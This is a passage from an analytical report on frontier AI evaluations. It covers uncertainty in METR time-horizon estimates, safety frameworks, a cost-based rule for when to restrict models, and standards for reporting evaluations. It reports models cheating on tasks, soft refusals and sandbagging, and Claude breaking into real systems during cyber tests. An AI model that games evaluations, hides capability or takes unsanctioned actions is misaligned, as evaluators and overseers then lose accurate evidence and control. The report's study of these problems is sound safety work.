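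METR's intervals already allow for repeated attempts. METR calculates them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data and refits the curve. It draws groups of related tasks first, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task. This captures much more of the uncertainty than treating every attempt as independent would, but it can't account for types of tasks that aren't in the suite.

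### Errors in the human times

A time horizon has a source of error that a pass rate doesn't, because it depends on how long people take to do the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate for those. In a research note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of 4.

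Even random errors in task times can bias the result. Suppose many tasks really take 8 hours, but METR has recorded times from 3 to 24 hours. The longest recorded times will mostly be overestimates, and a model that solves those tasks will appear to have solved 24-hour tasks. This inflates the strongest models' time horizons, which depend most on the longest tasks.

METR tried to measure the effect on Opus 4.6 with a method called SIMEX. It added more random error to the human times, recorded how the horizon changed, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This lowered the estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. But nobody has observed human times without error, so the method relies on extrapolation, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60% for the leading models. As a simpler check, METR treated every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour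 task, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

Another reanalysis, published pseudonymously on 29 November 2026, focused on the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%. But if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 either way. For Sol's 11.3 hours, that gives a range of about 5 to 26 hours before any allowance for chance or cheating.

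METR may well underestimate how long tasks take people, because it averages only the times of those who succeeded, and those who gave up might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. This is roughly enough to cancel the 30% reduction that METR suggested for random error in leading models, though nobody has shown that the two corrections can simply be combined. METR also points out that its contractors know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day, so the tasks look longer than they would be for that person.

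The doubling time, which measures how quickly horizons grow across model generations, moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate, but it matters if a decision depends on whether a model's horizon has passed a fixed number of hours. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time too.

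Zhao found that even a qualitative conclusion can depend on where the human times came from. In the main analysis, under the paper's assumptions, 9 of 10 leading models showed a clear rise in the risk of failure per minute of human time as tasks got longer. When Zhao used only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated, none showed a clear rise. Dropping the other tasks also changed the mix of tasks, so bad estimates may not fully explain the difference.

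### Few long tasks and the shape of the curve

A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's estimated time horizon. METR recalculated its estimates without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from the five public RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 had passed one of them every time, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it.

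METR thinks the result mainly shows how much a few tasks matter. The pattern could also suggest leaked answers, but Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

Horizon estimates for earlier models also depended on a small number of tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) pointed out that METR's task suite at the time had only 14 tasks in the 1-to-4-hour range, which contained the leading models' horizons for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the 1-to-2-hour tasks, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because its failures on all the 2-to-4-hour tasks lowered the whole curve. shash42 believed there were only six tasks in that range.

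Failures on very short tasks can raise the estimated time horizon. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task under 15 minutes to a success, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The fitted curve predicts that a strong model will pass almost every easy task, so even a few failures there make it shallower. Near the top of the suite, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

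Refusals and broken tools can therefore inflate a time horizon. If a strong model softly refuses some short tasks and METR records those refusals as ordinary failures, the model's estimated horizon may rise. Counting invalid runs as failures is cautious for a pass rate but may not be for a time horizon.

The standard curve also has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) explains that better performance on hard tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% time horizon. Other reasonable curves that METR tried reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most results stayed within the original intervals, mainly because those intervals were wide.

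METR modeled task difficulty as a straight-line function of the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a flexible curve instead and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their model predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did.

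The change made little difference to the strongest models, whose horizons lie well above the flat region. But the finding suggests that extrapolation is risky, because difficulty could level off or jump again beyond 30 hours. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found four statistical models that fit METR's data equally well and gave similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts.

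### Which errors more runs can reduce

Running the same tasks more often reduces only the error from chance in individual attempts, and METR has already removed most of that. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is two-thirds, as the GPT-5 results suggest, going from six to twelve attempts per task would narrow the margin of error on a success rate by about 2%, while doubling the number of independent tasks would narrow it by 29%.

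| Source of error | Example of its size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in individual attempts | About 10 points either way with 100 independent attempts | More attempts |
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way in a time horizon | More tasks, especially long ones |
| Cheated and refused runs | 30 points in the invented example | Reruns without the loopholes or refusals |
| Missed cheats | 3.5 points in the invented example | Better monitors and more human review |
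| Random error in human times | Intervals 14% wider | More timed human attempts |
| Systematic error in human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | Better data on who was timed and who gave up |
| Choice of curve | 50% horizons up to 35% lower | More tasks near the length at which the model starts to fail |

Evaluators can present these uncertainties more clearly by calculating the result under each plausible assumption, then showing the sampling error around each one, as METR did for two of its three Sol estimates. They shouldn't combine the uncertainties into one margin as if they were independent random errors, because the errors from cheated runs don't average out, and neither does a mistake that affects every human completion time.

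Running the same suite again would give Sol the same opportunities to cheat. To get a better estimate, METR would need to fix the long tasks on which it lost data and retest Sol on them. Even if Sol never cheated, the results would cover only five tasks of 16 hours or more.

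## Deciding whether a capability threshold has been crossed

Even after a careful audit, the estimate of a model's ability may span a wide range, and a capability threshold may fall inside that range. The developer then has to decide how likely it must be that the model has crossed the threshold before adding safeguards. Company policies and laws mostly leave that decision to the developer.

### What the policies and laws require

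Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets no numerical safety margin. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies instead on written arguments about risk.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and for a 6× buffer, a gap in scale between the tested model and one that would reach the threshold. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. It still wanted a buffer but considered the science of evaluations too immature to say how large one should be. A fixed buffer is little use to a developer that can't measure how far its model is from the threshold. In a review of the policy's first year, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Some tests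 had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it did not specify how far.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical capability also needs them during development. Version 2, from April 2025, commits OpenAI to testing models about as hard as a capable attacker would, with refusals reduced to a negligible rate. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on a model's ability but doesn't say how much higher the true ability might be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of Version 2, objects that the framework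 also doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards are adequate, and so commits OpenAI to little.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds, which are test results meant to signal that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of testing. An alert threshold leaves a margin below the dangerous level, but the framework gives no general rule for how large that margin should be.

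The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the only one of the five texts that explicitly requires a safety margin. The margin must account for weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that attackers get around. Developers who sign the code choose the margin's size themselves and must justify it.

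California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and to follow what they publish. It doesn't require a margin or any particular elicitation method.

| Text | Elicitation | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No set method | None |
| OpenAI's framework | Match a capable attacker and minimise refusals | None, but the result counts as a lower bound |
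| Google DeepMind's framework | Give the model suitable tools and agent software | Alert thresholds of no fixed size |
| EU code of practice | State of the art, and at least what likely attackers could manage | Required, but the developer sets the size |
| SB 53 | Not specified | None |

OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. A developer could comply with both and still use a margin too small to matter, although under the EU code it would have to defend that choice.

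### Acting because a danger can't be ruled out

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is the clearest example of acting before the evidence was complete. OpenAI relied on preliminary test results and expert opinion from the previous few days. To count as Critical in cybersecurity, a model must be able, without human help, either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. It would be very hard to show that a model can do neither.

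The precautions delayed work and used a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Some of these measures were a response to the Hugging Face incident, so doubt about Astra doesn't account for all of the delay and computing use.

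Twenty-five days after its first announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. The restrictions had therefore protected against a real danger. Waiting for confirmation would have meant working on a Critical model under weaker controls for almost a month.

Precautions can also be less burdensome than this. Writing a risk report, for example, takes some staff time but doesn't block any users. Anthropic's policy in early 2026 required a written case on the risks of misaligned behaviour once a model crossed the policy's AI research threshold. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It therefore promised to write sabotage risk reports for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the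 threshold.

The main argument against this approach is that it may restrict everything. As models get better, evaluators can rule out less, and a test that every new model passes can't rule out anything. The restrictions also affect people with good reasons to use the model, such as security staff.

The approach also rewards poor testing. A developer that elicits a model's abilities thoroughly will find more dangerous capabilities that it can't rule out, while one that runs a few weak tests may see only failures and conclude that the model is safe. "Cannot rule out" could also describe a 2% chance or a 60% chance, which call for different responses.

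### Relying on other evidence

METR had no usable score of its own for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models. It therefore concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

METR's conclusion that Sol fell short of the Critical threshold for self-improvement is easier to accept because the threshold is so high. OpenAI's framework defines it as a superhuman AI researcher, or as models making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping that up for months. METR could be wrong by a large factor and its conclusion would still hold. The same evidence would be much weaker support for a claim that Sol was just under a threshold that leading models were approaching.

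Even so, a trend predicts how capable a typical new model will be, and developers test each model partly to catch exceptions. The other benchmarks may not have been independent evidence either. If Sol cheated on METR's tasks, it could have cheated on those too, and a fault shared by both sets of tests would make their results agree even if both were wrong.

Comparing a new model with existing ones can also miss gains that build up in small steps. If each new model is 20% more capable than the last by some measure, none is far beyond the state of the art, but the tenth is about six times as capable as the original. So a developer eventually has to compare a model with the threshold itself.

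Other evidence is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the original test. OpenAI's supervised attacks with Astra met this standard, because leaked answers couldn't explain their success. Before testing, evaluators could also say which other evidence they will accept if the main score is unusable. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick whatever supports the release.

### Using the pace of progress

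Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. A company that had doubled its pace would then make a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year.

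Doubling the pace of progress therefore requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but that estimate depends on a very simple model of research.

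METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case on AI research risk and found that the case did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Measuring progress directly avoids relying on self-reports like these.

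In the autumn, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures. The figures are based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
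| Same data, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

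These estimates are so close to 2 that people with similar evidence reached different conclusions. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had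 not been crossed by then. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, believes that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two documents are compatible, because the system card describes a single model and the filing describes the direction of the company's research. But a developer can't use a threshold based on the pace of progress to decide which model to restrict.

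Problems with test scores also affect measurements of pace, since the index is built from those scores. If shortcuts inflate every generation's index by the same number of points, the growth rate is unaffected. But if newer models exploit more loopholes than older ones, the cheating will look like faster progress, and if newer models refuse more often, the refusals will partly hide any real acceleration.

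Progress data also arrives late, because by the time a trend has clearly steepened, the faster research has already happened. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. Letting a decision rest on forecasts solves this, but outsiders can't check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

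Anthropic also clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July to cover the case where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down. The threshold now isn't crossed if the overall pace of progress stays constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue at the same pace. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but a company could hand over most of its research to AI without crossing it.

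### A rule for when to restrict

None of the three approaches specifies how likely a danger has to be before a developer acts. The developer can work this out with a simple calculation if it is willing to compare how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold. Let *a* be the cost of restricting a model that turns out to be under it, and *m* the extra loss from failing to restrict one that is over it. If the developer restricts, it makes a mistake only when the model is under the threshold, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. If it doesn't restrict, the expected cost is *pm*. Restricting is better when

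*pm* > (1 − *p*)*a*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *m*).

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless restriction, the developer should restrict the model whenever *p*, the probability that it is over the threshold, is above 10%. A developer who waits until *p* passes 50% is treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

For Anthropic's AI research threshold, if we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true factor is above 2. Someone with that estimate could honestly say that the threshold had probably not been crossed, but the rule would still favour acting if a missed danger were more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless restriction. If we give equal weight to the lower estimate of 1.4, with a similar spread, the chance falls to about 20%, which is still twice the 10% cut-off.

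The rule assumes that restrictions prevent all of the loss. If they prevent only half, *m* should be halved, and the cut-off in the nine-to-one case rises from 10% to about 18%. Competition may also reduce the harm that a pause prevents. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's early policies committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that the world could become less safe if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue. This argument applies much less to measures such as better security, which don't require a company to fall behind.

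Developers should also apply the rule to each safeguard separately. Suppose a monitoring system costs a tenth as much as a full restriction and prevents half as much harm. If *m* is nine times *a*, the cut-off for monitoring is 0.1/(0.1 + 4.5), or about 2%. A developer that thinks there is a 5% chance of danger should therefore add monitoring but not the full restriction. Publishing a model's weights raises *m* because nobody can add safeguards afterwards, so the cut-off for such a release should be lower.

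Further testing is most useful when *p* is near the cut-off. In the nine-to-one case, when *p* is exactly 10%, either choice has an expected loss of 0.9*a*, and a perfect test would eliminate that loss. At 50%, restricting has an expected loss of 0.5*a*, so the same test would prevent less. The developer can restrict the model while it runs the test, as OpenAI did with Astra, and lift the restrictions if the result is reassuring.

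The hardest part is choosing *m* and *a*. Nobody knows how much harm a missed catastrophe would do. If *m* is 10,000 times *a*, the cut-off is 0.01%, far below any probability an evaluation could establish, and following the rule would mean restricting almost every model. The rule works better for specific, limited harms than for the end of civilisation. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it bears most of *a* through lost sales and delays, while the public bears most of *m*. If the developer counts only a third of the harm, a nine-to-one ratio of *m* to *a* becomes three to one, and the cut-off rises from 10% to 25%. Publishing the ratio would at least let others see the value judgment behind the decision.

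### Turning the rule into a safety margin

The rule also gives the numerical margin that the policies lack. Suppose the errors in a score roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval includes every important source of error, and nothing else is known about the model's ability. Then the developer should restrict the model when its score is within a certain distance below the threshold. The table gives that distance as a share of the gap between the score and the upper end of its 95% interval.

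| Cost of a missed danger compared with a needless restriction | Restrict when the probability exceeds | Margin as a share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | None |
| 4 times | 20% | 0.43 |
| 9 times | 10% | 0.65 |
| 19 times | 5% | 0.84 |
| 99 times | 1% | 1.19 |

If the threshold is a pass rate of 60% and the error is 10 points, a developer using the nine-to-one ratio would restrict any model that scored 53.5% or more. Better testing that halved the error would raise that cutoff to about 57%, so fewer models would be restricted needlessly.

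The margin for a time horizon should be a factor, because errors in time horizons are multiplicative. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours with an upper limit of 66 hours, which is 5.5 times as long. Raising 5.5 to the power of 0.65 gives a margin of about a factor of 3. With that margin, a developer that had set a threshold at 40 hours would have to act when a model's estimated horizon reached about 13 hours, just above the estimate for Opus 4.6.

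### How much uncertainty to assume

The last table gives suggested allowances for error in four common situations. Evaluators can use these figures as starting points until they can rerun the doubtful attempts. Each entry is marked as based on data or on judgment.

When a test has few shortcuts and elicitation is strong, ordinary sampling error is a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty in pass rates. For time horizons near the limit of what a test can measure, the Opus 4.6 interval is a reasonable estimate. Both are minimums, because repeated attempts at the same tasks and systematic mistakes in human completion times can add uncertainty.

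For a model that often cheats, the table starts from the score that counts cheats as failures and extends the range upwards. The bottom of the range should also be lower to allow for missed cheats. Sol is the only good example for time horizons, and a horizon from a test like that can't show that a model is below any threshold.

Refusals extend a pass rate upwards in the same way, if the other failures were full attempts. Their effect on a time horizon is less predictable because failures on short tasks can push the estimate up. No study has measured how large the effect usually is, so the factor of 5 in the table is a guess. It applies the size of Opus 4.6's upper error in both directions.

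It is better to treat sandbagging as a separate possibility than to widen the margin to cover it. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of being over the threshold if it tried its best and a 50% chance if it was sandbagging. With a 5% chance of sandbagging, the overall probability is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 6%, which is under a 10% cut-off. With a 20% chance of sandbagging, it is about 13%, and the developer should restrict the model even though its score hasn't changed. The 15 points in the table are loosely based on Astra, whose accuracy fell by 16 points when OpenAI told it to underperform, but a model that sandbagged by choice could hide much more.

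| Situation | Error to assume in a pass rate | Error to assume in a 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Few shortcuts and strong elicitation | 10 points either way for 100 independent attempts (data) | From 2 times lower to 5 times higher (data, one model) |
| Frequent detected cheating | Sampling error, plus the share of cheated attempts upwards (data) | 2 times lower, with no upper limit (data, one model) |
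| Many refusals | Sampling error, plus the share of refused attempts upwards (data) | 5 times either way (judgment) |
| Possible sandbagging | At least 15 points upwards if the model is sandbagging (judgment) | No upper limit if the model is sandbagging (judgment) |

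## Judging a published evaluation report

Most people who rely on an evaluation read only a system card (the developer's report on its safety tests) or an outside evaluator's summary, and never see a transcript. They need seven details to judge a score.

| What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and active safeguards | A safeguarded model's failures may be refusals, and a later version may be more capable |
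| Refusal rate, including soft refusals | A refused attempt isn't evidence of inability |
| Tools, token budget and number of attempts | A failure shows only what the model couldn't do with that set-up |
| Internet access | Access lets a model look up answers, but blocking it removes resources an attacker would have |
| Cheating found and how evaluators scored it | The scoring choice can change the result more than chance does |
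| Share of transcripts reviewed, and how | Finding no cheating means little if hardly anyone looked |
| The result that would have changed the decision | Without it, a developer can fit almost any score to the conclusion it prefers |

The test set-up can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, compares results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but METR had earlier reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable, but a reader who saw only its figures could have badly underestimated both models. The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its one AI research test, then about 0.72 after recalculating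 the score to allow several attempts.

Even a clear statement about internet access can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cyber tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases where Claude had broken into real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth case among them. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. A report should therefore state how many transcripts reviewers read and how they chose them.

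UK AISI deliberately left internet access on in the July 2026 test where agents acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in cyber tests, so its scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

The number of transcripts reviewed determines how much cheating a review can rule out. If reviewers read 100 random transcripts and find no cheating, they can exclude a cheating rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, provided they would recognise cheating. Cheating could then have added at most about 3 percentage points to the pass rate. That wouldn't change the conclusion if the score is 10 points above the level of concern, but it could if the score is only 2 points above.

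Evaluators should decide which result would change their conclusion before running a test. Stein-Perlman describes what can happen otherwise. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it considered its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, too easy to rule out danger any longer. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on that test and didn't mention its earlier judgment.

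### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 criteria in six categories. The criteria cover the model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation and the results that would rule a capability in or out. They also cover items missing from the table above, including the number of questions, an example question, checks on the scorer, a human baseline, the margin of error and any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

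None of the 28 criteria is specifically about refusal rates, internet access, cheating or transcript review. That makes some sense for biology tests, which are often sets of questions that give a model little to exploit, but readers of an agent test need those details. CAISI recommends publishing transcripts or, where that isn't possible, the test configuration and the method of review. After someone discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's history, outsiders used public logs of SWE-bench runs to check how much this had affected the leaderboard.

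In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were partly met by at least one report, but no single test came close to that number. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

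None of the three reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a specific result that would have disproved its conclusion. The last two are among the things a reader most needs to judge a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Small omissions in a report can hide real progress. OpenAI ran SecureBio's virology test in an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the format in its o3 report but didn't explain that it might hide a difference between the models.

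Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so other companies' reports from that time were probably worse. All three came out before STREAM, so the review can't show whether developers have improved since.

### Applying the list to GPT-6 Astra

In the biology section of OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a 60-question tacit-knowledge test before the adjustment for refusals and 90% after it, against a mark of 80%.

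The version of Astra that took the test still refused questions, so its raw score can't show that it lacks the capability. OpenAI published both the raw and adjusted scores, so readers can work out that the adjustment added 16 questions. Astra got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so its true score on questions like those could be above or below 80%. Counting the refusals as failures at the low end and successes at the high end, and including the margin of error, gives a range of about 51% to 98%.

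OpenAI also counted partial, cautious replies as correct. If a reviewer decided that 7 of these 16 replies were ordinary wrong answers, the adjusted score would fall to 78%, just below the threshold. There are only 60 replies in total, so two people could classify them all independently and report how often they disagreed.

Tools, internet access and cheating matter less on this multiple-choice test than on a hacking test, because each question takes few steps and tacit knowledge is hard to look up. Guessing is a more likely shortcut, and OpenAI could check for it by hiding the questions and showing the model only the answer choices.

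The 80% mark gives readers a clear comparison with experts. But OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra was High, and readers can't tell from the mark alone which combination of results would have led OpenAI to treat Astra as below High.

The evidence supports OpenAI's precaution, but it doesn't show that Astra could help a novice in a laboratory. Showing that would require an uplift study. Readers also cannot use the adjusted score to compare Astra with an older model that refused less. If OpenAI had cited the raw 63% as proof that Astra was safe, readers could have rejected that claim using OpenAI's own refusal figures.

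### Conclusions without enough support

In 2025, Stein-Perlman argued that company reports mostly failed to explain why their results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Yet o3 matched or beat experts on three of its four biology tests, and OpenAI considered the fourth nearly too easy to be useful. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what results would have put it over.

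Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area, but the only scores it published were from six multiple-choice tests, with no human results for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The experts took a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors Gemini, but the published scores alone still didn't support Google DeepMind's conclusion.

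The cyber sections had similar problems. OpenAI based its case partly on its models not doing well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. But its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI didn't say what score would cause concern.

These examples are from spring 2025, and the criticism applies less to decisions like the one on Astra. A developer that treats a model as dangerous needs good evidence that its safeguards work, but it doesn't need to prove that the model is safe without them. The criticism still applies when a developer argues that a risk is low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) made much the same objection to Anthropic's February case. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too imprecise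 to verify or disprove.

Stein-Perlman thinks that companies could easily explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, but that better elicitation and outside accountability would take more effort.

### Why companies withhold details

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers also keep test questions private so that later models don't learn the answers.

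These are good reasons to withhold a working exploit or a full set of biology questions, but much weaker reasons to withhold a refusal rate, the share of transcripts reviewed or the result that would have changed a decision. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question from a private test, with hazardous parts blacked out if necessary. That would show readers what the test measures while keeping the other questions secret.

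Trade secrets are harder to handle because evidence about risk may also be valuable to competitors. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, publishing the information could increase the risk that the assessment was meant to measure. But outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to keep the information secret.

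Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which often lack the detail needed to copy a method. Outside scientists could bring different incentives to debates about safety standards, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from faster development. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had done good work. Cotra accepts that there are limits. METR published the methods of its Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code.

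STREAM lets a developer get credit for sensitive details it leaves out of its report if an outside party confirms them. This helps readers only if that party has enough access to check the details and enough freedom to report problems.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

METR's recent work shows how much these terms vary.

| Work | What METR could see | Company control over publication |
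|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Leading internal models, raw reasoning and private information about their use and monitoring | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw, but couldn't veto the public report |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
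| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |

METR evaluated Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The access was still valuable because a "railfree" model, evidently one without its usual safeguards, helps distinguish refusal from inability, and raw reasoning can reveal plans that don't appear in a model's actions.

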